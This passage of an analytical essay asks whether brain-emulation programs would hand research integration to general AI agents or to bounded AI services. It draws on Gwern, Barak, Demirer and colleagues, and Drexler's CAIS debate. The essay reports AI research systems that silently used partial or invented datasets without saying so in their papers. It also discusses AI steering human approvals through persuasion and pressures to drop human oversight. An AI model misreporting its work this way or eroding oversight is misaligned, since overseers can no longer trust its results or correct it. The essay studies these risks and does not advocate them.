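People who stress integration can argue that it saves the most time in deciding what the microscopes record. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slow progress on worms partly to a "critical lack of vertical integration" and partly to immature technology. Modelers such as OpenWorm's had to work with scattered datasets, and no single laboratory had all the expertise a full model needs. Schons likewise describes the work as siloed across academic labs. If they are right, poor integration is one cause of the data shortage.

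Good integration can also make some experiments unnecessary. A fly has about 140,000 neurons, so stimulating each one and measuring its effect on every other would mean testing nearly 20 billion pairs. Only about 0.01% of those pairs share a synapse. If experimenters use the connectome to choose which pairs to test, they have about 2 million left.

That saving assumes that neurons without a shared synapse have little direct effect on each other, which may not be true. When researchers measured how signals traveled between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons, the signals often didn't follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. If flies are similar, some of the skipped experiments would have been important.

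The choice of what to scan could matter even more. A contributor to the online discussion *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* argues that a scan has to measure the density of many proteins, probably dozens, in each neuron's membrane. The contributor also mentions neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's rival hypothesis that the human brain has only a few hundred types of cell and that a cell's shape is enough to identify its type. If Seung is right, electron microscopy might record enough; otherwise, a team would need expansion microscopy with several rounds of staining. At the memo's rate of four to six proteins per round, 24 proteins would take four to six rounds and multiply the imaging time by the same number.

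A program could look into this cheaply before starting a full scan. Modelers could take a small piece of tissue that others had both recorded and stained, and see which proteins improve their predictions. Suppose a mouse scan takes five years, has a probability p of recording everything the model needs, and has to start over if it doesn't. The expected scanning time in years is then

5 / p

If p is 50%, that is ten years. If a pilot study raises p to 80%, it falls to just over six, even though the microscopes run no faster. A real team would probably save less, because it would learn from its first failure and might not have to repeat the whole scan. But avoiding one wasted scan could still save years.

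But integration doesn't make any single experiment faster. If the design of one batch of neurons depends on the results of the last, the program has to wait for each to mature in turn, however well its teams share data. Planning can't replace all of these experiments either. Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers can learn which biological details an emulation needs only by building models and testing them. Today's models are too crude to show which proteins a mouse scan should record, so the first full scan could easily miss some of them.

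The time integration could save therefore depends on how many experiments have to wait for an earlier result. The memo's estimate includes two to four batches of neurons and one or two rounds of mouse tests. If each took three to six months, they would take a year or two in total. Schons, whom the memo quotes, expects dozens of sequential steps and thinks the core bottlenecks lie in handling tissue. If 36 of those steps each needed an experiment of the same length, the experiments alone would take 9 to 18 years.

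## The case that programs will hand integration to general agents

Even where experiments limit how fast a program can move, their results often sit until someone can review them. A recording may be ready on Friday night when the only person who can judge it is busy until Wednesday. A program could remove such delays by letting an AI system check the results and start the next step, though neurons that need months to mature would still take that long.

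Some people expect programs in a hurry to hand more and more integration to general agents, until the agents do most of it. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that AI systems that act will beat those that only advise, because they work faster and learn better. In a more recent economic model, organizations can save so much by skipping checks that they give AI even the steps that people do better.

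### People as the slowest step

Gwern takes high-frequency trading as an example. If the person overseeing the software accounts for half the time each decision takes, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast, however good the software gets. (This is an instance of Amdahl's law, by which the slowest parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest.)

The faster the software, the more the firm gains by removing the person. Suppose the software and the person each spend ten minutes in turn on a decision. Removing the person doubles the speed. If the software needs only one minute, removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast. Gwern concludes that a firm may then accept an AI that is worse than the person in many other respects.

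People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of software, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves the software suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided the games. Players now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

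Proofreading could go the same way if people came to introduce more errors than they removed, but a program would have trouble telling when that had happened. Chess players find out who won within hours, whereas when a proofreader wrongly overrules the software, the mistake may not show up until someone tests a model months later.

A shortage of staff can have the same effect as a need for speed. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough drone pilots, and cites signs that their workload was gradually leading them to approve decisions without scrutiny. Emulation programs would also be short of integrators. If the tools produced ten times as many results for the same staff, each result would get a tenth of the attention, and people might still sign off on every decision without really making it.

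These examples come from markets and war, where slow competitors lose. Brain emulation is a tiny field, and a laboratory can spend another week checking a connectome without losing out to a rival. The pressure there probably comes more from funders and deadlines, such as the limited lifespan of a focused research organization. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and fear of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents. Eric Drexler, who proposes many bounded AI services in place of one general agent, denies that competition favors handing strategic decisions to AI.

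Still, a laboratory that wants a general agent can buy one from an AI developer instead of building it. In the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one reply describes agents as the default result of AI development, which developers could avoid only by coordinating.

### Choosing data and experiments

Gwern also argues that acting helps an AI learn. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose to only answer questions. With enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should therefore do at least as well as the tool. It should usually do better, because it can gather the data it most needs.

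A simple case shows how large the gain can be. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much current makes a certain neuron fire, to within 1% of the possible range. If the researcher has to fix all the tests in advance, it takes 99 evenly spaced ones. If each test can depend on the last, the researcher can start in the middle, see whether the neuron fires, and halve the remaining range each time. Seven tests are then enough, because 2⁷ is 128. In general, to find the threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes roughly

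1/ε tests fixed in advance, or log₂(1/ε) tests chosen one by one

Gwern cites this kind of result from research on active learning, in which a program picks the examples it will learn from. The essay's best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It reached professional level by predicting the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never come up in human games. Brain modelers likewise need to stimulate neurons in experiments as well as record them passively.

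But choosing each test based on the last result doesn't require a general agent. A few lines of code can do it by halving a range, and so can a person working by hand. The agent's advantage is that it doesn't pause between tests, which matters a lot if a test takes a second and the cell will be dead in an hour.

It matters much less if each test takes months. Suppose researchers want to know how much of some protein a neuron needs before its synapses can strengthen, and they can only set the amount when they start growing the cells. If a batch takes one to three months to mature, seven tests in a row take 7 to 21 months, while growing 99 dishes at once takes one to three months. A good compromise is to grow ten dishes, which narrow the range to an eleventh, and then ten more, which narrow it to less than 1% of the original. The two rounds take two to six months. Someone has to choose the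 amounts for the second round, but spending a day or two on that would hardly delay the result.

So the learning argument is strong for quick work, such as stimulating living cells or fitting models, but weak for the slow experiments that may determine how long the program takes. Gwern also acknowledges that systems which choose their own data are harder to build and can need much more computing to train.

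### Barak's reply

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model trained only to predict text to a forklift. A forklift has no goals, but an ordinary person driving one can lift more than a champion strongwoman. Similarly, a person or an AI agent could use the model's intelligence to do more than they could alone.

His main reason is how much computing each kind of training uses. A language model learns to predict from a fixed store of text, and it can take far more small training steps than it could if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. Barak estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computing behind a system like GPT-3.5, with a light "adapter" added afterwards to make it a useful chatbot. In reply to Gwern, he wrote that tools and agents specialize rather than compete. In his view, the predictor provides most of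 the intelligence, and people can build agents on top of it for jobs that require action.

The 99.9% figure is now out of date. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the computing used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models. In the final training of its largest reasoning model, about 8% of the processor time came after the base model was complete, and most of that went to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from rewards. Including experiments and failed runs, reinforcement learning took about a sixth of the computing for the whole family. The most efficient share for reinforcement learning may be higher still. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), this share rose from about 20% to 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. Those models are tiny by current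 standards, so the figure for large ones could be quite different.

Prediction still takes most of the computing in all these cases, so Barak's general point holds. If he is right, an emulation program wouldn't lose much intelligence by using its AI as a tool. The same model could interpret a recording for a person or run the next test itself.

That weakens Gwern's argument about learning but not the one about speed. Barak says he doesn't expect tools to bring the same economic benefits as agents, and he doesn't think people must always stay involved. One commenter replied that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes people to do so. Barak agreed that developers can build agents this way.

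### How an AI chain saves human checks

Both sides of that exchange treat the choice between tools and agents as a choice about the whole system. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) instead look at single steps and what happens between them. They model a firm whose work is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the output. The firm can also pass the output of one AI step straight to another without checking it.

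An AI chain is a series of consecutive steps that AI performs, with a person checking only the final output. For example, a data scientist asks an AI for a report. The AI finds the data, analyzes it and writes a draft, and the data scientist reads only the draft.

If any step in the chain fails, the whole attempt fails and the AI has to try again. With a probability of success q for each step, and c hours of a person's time to request and check one attempt, the chain takes on average

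c / (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)

hours of human work. Adding a step lowers the chance of success but doesn't add a check.

Suppose step A in an emulation program is matching the cells in a recording of a small piece of tissue to the neurons in its connectome, and step B is fitting the model's synapses to that recording. Checking either step takes 2 hours. AI succeeds at A with probability 0.9 and at B with probability 0.8. A person can do A by hand in 1.5 hours but would need days for B, so AI always does B.

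| How the program does A | Human time for A and B |
|---|---|
| A person does it by hand | 1.5 + 2/0.8 = 4.0 hours |
| AI does it and a person checks it | 2/0.9 + 2/0.8 = 4.7 hours |
| AI does it in a chain with B | 2/(0.9 × 0.8) = 2.8 hours |

Taken alone, A takes 1.5 hours by hand and 2.2 hours with the AI. Better AI could not make it faster than doing A by hand, because checking even a perfect result takes 2 hours. But in a chain, giving A to the AI saves 1.2 hours, and it would save time as long as the AI succeeded at A more than 62.5% of the time. So a program could sensibly have people do A for years, then give it to AI as soon as AI became good enough at B.

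Longer chains save more human time if the AI is reliable. When every step has the same probability q of success, human time per step is lowest in a chain of about −1/ln q steps, which is roughly ten steps at 90% reliability and a hundred at 99%. On these assumptions, an improvement from 90% to 99% would lead a program to check its AI a tenth as often. The calculation also assumes that checking the end of a hundred-step chain is no harder than checking a single step, which is hard to believe.

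The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues compare two jobs, which might each have five steps that AI always gets right and five that it gets right 10% of the time. A person needs 5 hours to do any step by hand and 1 hour to check one. If easy and hard steps alternate, the job takes 30 hours. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI can do all five in one chain with one check, and the job takes 26 hours. Peyman Shahidi, a coauthor, said in an interview for Kristin Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* that a single step that is very hard for AI can undermine a whole chain. In an emulation program, a chain is therefore most likely to form in the computing steps from aligning images to finding synapses. Steps that require someone to handle tissue would interrupt a chain.

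Chains can also change whom a program employs. In another of the paper's examples, the first of two steps requires a highly skilled person and is hard for AI, while the second is easy but slow by hand. As AI improves, the labor cost falls gradually from 18 to about 12.5 units. Then chaining the two steps under a single, less-skilled worker becomes the cheapest option, and the cost starts to fall steeply toward 2. When the firm switches, AI still fails at the hard step about four times in five. The firm can tolerate this because retries are cheap and the remaining worker is sure to notice when the chain has failed.

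That last condition is doubtful in brain emulation, because the skilled person who used to match cells to neurons is the one most likely to recognize a bad match, and the chain removes the need to employ them.

### When the final check gets harder

The saving in the worked example depends on the final check staying short. If nobody has checked A, the person checking B may have to look for mistakes in both. With a final check of c hours, the chain takes c/0.72 hours. This is less than the alternative's 4.0 hours only if c is below about 2.9, so an extra 53 minutes of checking would eliminate the saving.

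This assumes that checking B still takes 2 hours when a person has done A by hand. If B became harder to check whether or not a person had done A, the chain would still take less time until the check reached 10.8 hours. The extra work of finding early errors in a late output is what slows the chain.

Early errors can be very hard to see there. If the AI matches a recorded cell to the wrong neuron in step A, the fitting in step B can hide the mistake, as it did with the merged neuron in the fly example. Someone who only compares the model with the recording will then miss the error and approve the model.

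*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found something similar in machine-learning research. The researchers tested two open-source AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Both systems sometimes used only part of the dataset they were given, or made up a new one, without saying so in the paper. The researchers then had a language model look for methodological flaws. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. The AI models are now old, and newer ones may be better at both research and auditing. But the extra information would still help, and a person could easily need another 53 minutes to read it.

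A program may not notice the problem, because missed errors make a chain look faster. Suppose the final check misses half of the errors in A when B has otherwise gone well. Then 72% of attempts are correct and pass, and another 4% pass with an error. The average human time falls from 2.8 to 2.6 hours, but about 5% of the accepted results contain an error. After ten such chains, there is a 42% chance that at least one accepted result is wrong.

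The formula also leaves out elapsed time, which matters more than wages to a program meant to save decades. Suppose each attempt at B runs for r days, the AI does A almost instantly, and people take w days to start any task that needs them. The chain then takes (r + w)/0.72 days on average. If a person does A first, the two steps take w + (r + w)/0.8 days. The chain finishes sooner only if r is less than about 6.2 times w. If people take one day to start a task, the chain is faster for runs of up to about six days. If a run takes two weeks, having a person do A is about a day quicker, because a mistake in A would waste the whole run.

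### Evidence from other jobs

Demirer and colleagues tested three of their model's predictions against data on US jobs. They took about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from O*NET, a US government database, and used existing ratings of which tasks AI could speed up. To see where people actually used AI, they relied on a dataset from Anthropic that matches conversations with its model Claude to O*NET tasks. The dataset had usable labels for 2,347 of the tasks, and they counted the rest as done by hand. O*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so they had an AI model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence.

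If chains save time, AI tasks should come in runs, and to some extent they did. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, clearly longer than in 1,000 datasets with the task order shuffled or in 1,000 with the AI labels shuffled.

The model also predicts that people will use AI less in occupations where the tasks that suit it are scattered. To test this, the researchers merged neighboring AI-suitable tasks into blocks, then divided the combined number of blocks and remaining tasks by the original number of tasks. A higher ratio means more scattering. When the ratio was 0.1 higher, the share of tasks done with AI was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower.

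This result is weaker than it looks. The ratio also falls when an occupation has more tasks that AI could speed up with extra software, and the researchers didn't control for the number of such tasks. When they left these tasks out of the ratio, they found no statistically significant effect.

Their last prediction is that people are more likely to use AI for a task if they use it for the tasks on either side. The researchers compared 10,708 tasks, grouping similar activities from different occupations. People were 10 to 13 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task just before or just after. The difference shrank to 4 to 6 points in comparisons within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. In those comparisons, using AI for tasks two places away made almost no difference.

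Demirer and colleagues don't claim that any of this is causal, and they acknowledge that their data cover only the use of Claude. Their sequences also come from an AI model's guess about how people work, although ten differently worded prompts gave similar results. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, so most runs were a single task rather than a chain.

A more basic problem is that the researchers counted neighboring AI tasks as a chain whether or not anyone had checked the output in between. People who use Claude for two tasks in a row may read everything it writes. The tests therefore support the idea that AI use is clustered, but they don't show that people skip checks, which is where the savings in the theory come from.

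### Whether the chain has to be one agent

The model concerns firms that know their steps in advance and want to spend less on labor. Researchers often can't choose their next step until they see the last result. The model also doesn't show that one general agent must do the whole chain. The formula is the same whether a single agent does both A and B or two narrow tools do one each, with a short script passing the file between them.

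A general agent might do somewhat better than the script, because it could notice during B that something had gone wrong in A. If it caught and fixed half of its mistakes in A, the chain would take 2.6 hours of human time instead of 2.8. That saves 9 minutes, compared with the 73 minutes that the program saves by chaining the steps. In this example, nearly all the benefit comes from skipping a check, which a program could do without a general agent.

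The case for a general agent is stronger where the work keeps changing. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Nick Bostrom argues that writing special software for every task in a modern economy would take so long that some of the tasks would change before anyone finished. An emulation program could have a similar problem, because a new stain or microscope changes the next tool's input. Engineers would then have to rewrite the script that connects the tools, while a general agent might adapt by itself.

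An agent could also investigate failures nobody planned for, like the false firing of motor neuron M in the fly example, whereas a fixed script can only test for causes someone thought of beforehand.

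## The case that integration can be automated without a general agent

When fixed scripts are no longer enough, a program could still avoid relying on one general agent by using many narrower AI systems, including some that build new ones when the old ones no longer fit. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest account of this arrangement, which it calls comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

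A service does a bounded task, such as tracing the neurons in one block of images, with limited time and resources. The services are comprehensive because they include developing new services. If a laboratory changed its stain and the segmentation software stopped working, a development service could train and test a replacement. This would answer Bostrom's objection that writing special software for every task takes too long.

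Drexler's services can include agents that act over many steps, such as the software in a self-driving car, but he sees little reason to build a single agent that contains every ability, rewrites itself and pursues goals in the world. He argues that such an agent would need the same division of labor as the services but would hide it. With separate services, people can test each part and have rival services check each other's results.

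### Coordinating specialists

Something still has to decide which service does what. In section 38 of the report, Drexler argues that this takes little of the specialists' knowledge. A company may need experts in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but it would gain almost nothing by merging their daily work. Whoever coordinates them to run a chemical plant, for example, needs only a small part of what each expert knows, so coordination could be one more specialized service.

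Drexler's example from AI is a translation system that researchers built in 2017. A router sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, which started out alike and developed specialties during training. The researchers trained the router and the networks together on a huge number of translations with known answers. But the tools in a brain-emulation program come from different laboratories, and years may pass before anyone can test the whole model.

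Drexler's argument works well for scheduling and file conversion, but settling conflicts is harder. In the fly example, the coordinator could look for the cause of motor neuron M's false firing by collecting an error estimate from each service involved. Suppose the segmentation service reports a 5% chance that it made a relevant mistake, the recording service 2% and the physiology service 1%. If the errors are independent and exactly one service is at fault, the chances that it is each of these are about 63%, 25% and 12%, respectively. The coordinator can then order a second look at the segmentation without needing any information about microscopes.

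If the segmentation service underestimates its chance of error and reports 1%, the chances become 25%, 50% and 25%. The coordinator then treats the recording as the most likely cause and may order weeks of unnecessary experiments. Someone who knew how often tracing software fails where sections are missing would distrust the 1%. A coordinator without that task-specific knowledge depends on services that estimate their own errors accurately.

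### Matching tasks to services

In section 39, Drexler describes how software could find the right service for a task. It would represent each task and each service as a vector, a list of numbers, and place services near the tasks they do well. A common measure of how close a task t is to a service s is

cos θ = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

This equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common.

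A toy version might use three numbers, for light microscopy, mouse tissue and tracing. The task of tracing mouse neurons in expansion-microscopy images is (1, 1, 1). A service that traces mouse neurons in electron-microscope images, (0, 1, 1), scores 0.82. One that picks out cells in calcium-imaging films of fish, (1, 0, 0), scores 0.58, so the software would try the tracing service. A real system would use far more numbers and learn them from records of how well each service had performed.

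The search for a suitable service would take almost no time. Drexler cites an algorithm that the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products, which finds the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. He pictures services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. When a task falls in a gap between tiles, a slower service would train a new system to fill it. If that failed, a broader and still slower service would do the research needed to invent a new method.

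A program could probably build up the necessary records for segmentation, but physiology inference has too few verified answers. Matching software also needs to be given a task. It can find a service to check whether a segmentation error caused M's false firing, but a person or a planning service would first have to suspect that error.

### Participation, guidance and monitoring

In section 24, Drexler distinguishes three roles for people. They participate when the work has to wait for them, guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, and monitor it by watching for problems that require them to step in. He argues that only participation necessarily delays the work, because people can guide and monitor it while it continues.

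Suppose an AI system can produce a new version of tracing software every hour. If a person has to approve each version, the system will make one on Friday evening and then wait until Monday. If the person instead sets an accuracy target on Friday evening, there will be about 60 versions to choose from on Monday morning.

Drexler makes this argument only for basic AI research, which produces things like algorithms and training methods. He sets aside work that directly affects the world, and expects much of it to need extensive human involvement. This exception matters a lot for brain emulation, because researchers can delete bad software but can't restore a brain that an automated laboratory has cut up incorrectly.

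So section 24 doesn't show that supervising a brain-emulation program's laboratory work would add no time. Support for that claim has to come from section 28, where Drexler discusses biomedical research.

Drexler argues that nobody would sensibly treat cancer research as one task for one system. He is responding to a well-known worry that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Even a single diagnostic test draws on many kinds of expertise. Separate AI services could develop techniques, run experiments and model the biology, while others compared research proposals and managed projects. He expects AI to take over the full range of technical and managerial tasks in this way, a few at a time.

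People would keep a strong role in decisions about spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment of patients, partly because laws and institutional rules require it. AI could help them by describing how a research plan would affect people and by predicting which parts would concern a reviewer, so that the reviewer could look at those parts first.

A brain-emulation program would fit this description fairly well, since it would be expensive and involve experiments on live animals. But in section 28 Drexler sketches a way to organize research, and he supports it with general reasoning rather than a working example. He writes that progress could be "incremental, yet swift" but doesn't estimate how much time the human decisions would take.

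### Keeping strategic decisions

Drexler agrees with Gwern that a high-frequency trading firm loses money if it waits for a person to decide. In section 27 he calls such choices tactical and contrasts them with strategic ones, which have higher stakes and less urgency. An AI that can make an excellent strategic decision can also offer people a list of excellent options. They lose little by taking a few days to choose, and they can approve rules in advance for events that need a fast response. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

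Choosing which proteins to stain for before a five-year scan is a strategic decision in this sense. A week of discussion would add about 0.4% to the schedule and could prevent a wasted scan.

People who choose from an AI's list could still lose control if the AI learned to steer their choices. Suppose experiment X would yield 10 units of progress and has a 50% chance of approval, while Y would yield 6 and has a 90% chance. An AI that tries to maximize expected progress would favor Y, which has an expected value of 5.4 units, compared with 5 for X, and it could raise that value by making its proposal more persuasive. Drexler would instead score each proposal by its value if people accept it. X then scores 10 and Y scores 6, and persuasion doesn't change either score. He warns that competition may still favor AI systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice.

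His argument deals with urgency, but the number of decisions may be a bigger problem for a brain-emulation program. Suppose mapping one cubic millimeter of a mouse brain requires 1,000 small decisions, such as whether to rerun a step, and each takes someone ten minutes. That adds up to about 167 hours of work, and at the same rate the whole mouse brain would take about 83,000 hours, or 42 person-years. None of these decisions is strategic or especially urgent, so it isn't obvious that people should keep making them.

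Drexler answers this in section 23 by proposing that AI predict what people would approve of and consult them only when a choice is likely to concern them and their approval is uncertain. If 5% of the choices went to people, the work would fall to about two person-years. But he notes that a model of human approval can miss consequences that nobody foresaw. A reviewer might approve a change that looks harmless but ruins a later step, and a good model of that reviewer would predict the approval.

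### Whether one system would do better

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed these ideas with Drexler over several months, replied in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought that in the longer run, powerful services would be hard to make safe, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

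Ngo argued that some tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Byrnes thinks that turning a brain map into a working model is similar. Ngo accepts that an advanced AI may have separate parts, but he doubts that parts and connections simple enough for people to specify, or even understand, can compete with ones the AI learns for itself.

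Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report in 2019, said that unified agents seem to work better. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. Shah expected services to come first because they need less data and computing. He expected unified systems to then replace them task by task, while people used services for newer and harder tasks.

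Drexler answered that a broad set of abilities involves many different inputs and outputs, so nobody can train it end to end as a single task. He also argued that whatever integrates skills inside an agent could integrate services. For example, developers could jointly train services that often work together, or let services exchange vectors instead of text. Shah replied that such closely connected services would be hard to inspect, which would remove much of their advantage over an agent.

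Shah's own reasoning favors separate tools for brain emulation, at least for now. End-to-end training needs many matched examples, which are scarce in neuroscience. A system that learned to go directly from brain images to behavior might also be only a simulation rather than an emulation, so researchers need a connectome they can inspect along the way.

This shows only that the tools should stay separate. A general model that had learned to plan from other kinds of work could still coordinate them. Ngo expected that combining services for new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world, and that the "overseer" would have to carry out and monitor complicated plans over long periods. An overseer with its own goals could use the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services too. If so, they would disagree about how well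 that version could compete.

In the fly example, one service could list possible causes of M's firing, another could design tests and a third could estimate their cost. Each has a limited job, but the first requires knowledge of microscopes, chemistry and neurons. Drexler points out that translation also draws on broad knowledge of the world, and that a system can have this knowledge and still only translate.

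### Assembling services into an agent

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, asked why nobody would simply combine the services. Someone could connect a planning service to one that carries out the plans, and let the pair call on other services over the internet. Dai thought Drexler had argued fairly well that agents wouldn't arrive before services, but not that agents would be hard to build once the services existed.

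Shah suspected that Drexler wouldn't count this pair as the kind of agent he argued against. Each half does a bounded job, and a person can read the plan before it is carried out. Dai had pointed out that someone in a hurry could adapt the planner to write for the machine instead of for human readers.

Drexler concedes in the report that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services would make agents easier to build. He thinks someone will probably build a general agent "unless actively prevented", but he claims that people can get the same abilities without one. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* (2026), who took part in the original debate, complained that Drexler tends to ignore important questions when others raise them.

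The two sides mean somewhat different things by an agent. Drexler's main target was a single system that rewrites itself and pursues goals in the world. If a general agent only has to plan and act across different kinds of task, Dai's pair qualifies once it runs without a person approving its plans. A brain-emulation program could create such an agent by accident if a person approved 200 plans in a row without changing any, and someone then dropped the approval step to save time.

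Ngo predicted this kind of pressure. He wrote that if a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, a company has no reason to keep the executive, and it may end up with one system that makes decisions and acts on them. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. So the same software could support Drexler's arrangement or the one his critics expected, depending on whether people keep reading the plans.

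### Foundation models

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett returned to the report in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). He thought Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had understood the report to describe companies training a separate model from scratch for each task, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this.

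Barnett used made-up prices to show the difference. Suppose a separate model costs $1 trillion per task, while a foundation model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task. In billions of dollars, automating n tasks costs

1,000n with separate models, or 999 + n with a foundation model

Automating one task costs the same with a separate model as with a foundation model. Automating ten costs $10 trillion with separate models and just over $1 trillion with a foundation model. Once someone had paid for the foundation model, automation would therefore spread quickly. If integration works like this, a brain-emulation program might quickly automate most of its hand-offs, instead of building services for them one at a time over decades.

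Barnett still expected specialized models to be useful because smaller ones are cheaper to run. But he warned that many of them would be built on the same few foundation models and could share their faults. This weakens Drexler's proposal to have services check each other. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of segmentation errors will together miss only 1%. If they both miss the same errors, they will together still miss 10%, and the second check will only give people false confidence in the result.

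### Drexler's later revisions

When Drexler revisited the report in 2023, he wrote that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but that language models had shown one general technology could provide many of them. He acknowledged that this weakened his argument about the complexity of general agents, and that such agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable or safer than a set of task-focused ones.

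*The Open Agency Model* compares an agent with an "agency", an organization of AI systems in which planning models propose ways to reach whatever goal people give them. It argues that an agent may defend its goals against change, whereas an agency takes its goals as prompts. A commenter objected that corporations and ant colonies have many parts and can still be very hard to redirect. A brain-emulation program with dozens of services built around one imaging method could also be hard to redirect, even if none of the services had goals of its own.

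By 2025 Drexler had given general models a central place. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he describes large models as orchestrators, which keep track of the context and direct smaller specialists. "Generality is a specialty", as he puts it. His economic argument is that the computing needed to train a model grows with its size times the amount of training data. Since developers increase the data in proportion to the size, the cost grows with the square of the size:

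C ∝ N²

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model. The computation needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. Together, the 10,000 small models would have 100 times as many parameters as the single large one.

This counts only computing. Drexler acknowledges that specialized models also require experts to choose the training data and judge the results, though he expects AI assistants to make that much easier. Brain emulation is short of both experts and data, so researchers could buy the computing for many more specialized models than they could train well.

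Drexler's biomedical example is Biomni, from a group at Stanford, in which a language model directs 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Like a shared file format, the language model reduces the number of links people have to build, from as many as 49,141 (one for each pair of resources) to 314 (one for each resource). Its developers call Biomni a "general-purpose biomedical AI agent". Drexler considers the word "agentic" more confusing than helpful and thinks what matters is that AI systems can coordinate. But Biomni shows how far his idea of AI services had moved toward what others call a general agent.

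Drexler also claims that large technology companies already use orchestrated systems widely. For details he relies on an AI-written footnote, which he tells readers not to cite as fact. He also sees a new risk, because an orchestrator with few abilities of its own could direct enormous AI resources.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), Drexler is more explicit about who does each part of a large project. Several AI models propose competing plans and criticize each other's. People choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialized systems then carry out bounded tasks with set budgets and limited authority, and people revise the plans when they see the results. The headline on Drexler's ideas in *Import AI 441* (Clark, 2026) describes them as about the institutions people need to direct AI.

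A brain-emulation program could use this arrangement when a model fails a test. For motor neuron M, one AI might attribute the failure to the segmentation and another to the recording. Each would propose an experiment and criticize the other's. A scientist would choose one experiment, and automated equipment would run it. If models of thousands of neurons failed in the same week, the scientist could instead approve general policies for such failures. An orchestrator would then have to decide which policy applied to each neuron, so it would make most of the difficult judgments instead of the scientist.

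### How the forecasts have fared

Drexler expected many systems with different roles and expected people to keep control of strategy. Ngo and Shah expected unified systems to eventually outperform collections of services, and Ngo also expected pressure to remove people from decisions. Both sides can cite systems like Biomni as evidence, because a single general model does the coordinating, as Ngo and Shah would have predicted, but relies on hundreds of separate tools, as Drexler would have predicted.

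In 2023, Barnett and a commenter on his essay disagreed about how to score this. The commenter argued that copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had the same memories and mostly the same values, so they were closer to a unified agent than readers of Drexler's report would have expected. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 wasn't very modular but said it was still a bounded service because its copies didn't work together toward long-term goals. Another commenter recalled that Drexler could imagine the entire system of services on one floor of an AI company's building, so the dominance of a few companies doesn't count against him.

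The forecasts about control are harder to judge because neither Drexler, who expected people to keep making the strategic decisions, nor Ngo, who expected them to stop, gave a date. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, written by an admirer of his work, cautions that Drexler is describing what people could build, not quite predicting how they will build AI or prescribing how they should. He has said little about when people might want an agent anyway.

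## How much of a program's time goes into integration

Handing integration to an agent or a set of services can save only the time that integration takes now. No large neuroscience project appears to have published how much time that is. Researchers have timed single tasks, such as correcting a traced neuron, and often report how long a microscope ran. They don't usually log the hours they spend converting files, tracking down contradictions or deciding what to do next.

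The records of five projects still give a rough idea of how much of a program's time goes into integration. FlyWire mapped a fly's brain. MICrONS combined recordings and wiring from one piece of mouse cortex, and the International Brain Laboratory (IBL) ran a single experiment in many laboratories. The Human Brain Project employed hundreds of European researchers in a field that disagreed about the project's aims, and OpenWorm tried to build a working model of a worm.

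### Proofreading and integration

Proofreading is the best-documented human work in brain mapping. A broad definition of integration would include it, because it is a form of checking. But proofreaders mostly finish the segmentation that software started, and they would have to do this even if nobody planned to use the map with any other tool. Better segmentation software removes most of that work, but it helps much less with matching a traced neuron to a cell in a recording or working out why a model contradicts an experiment. Counting proofreading as integration would make integration look very large today and then seem to mostly disappear as segmentation improves.

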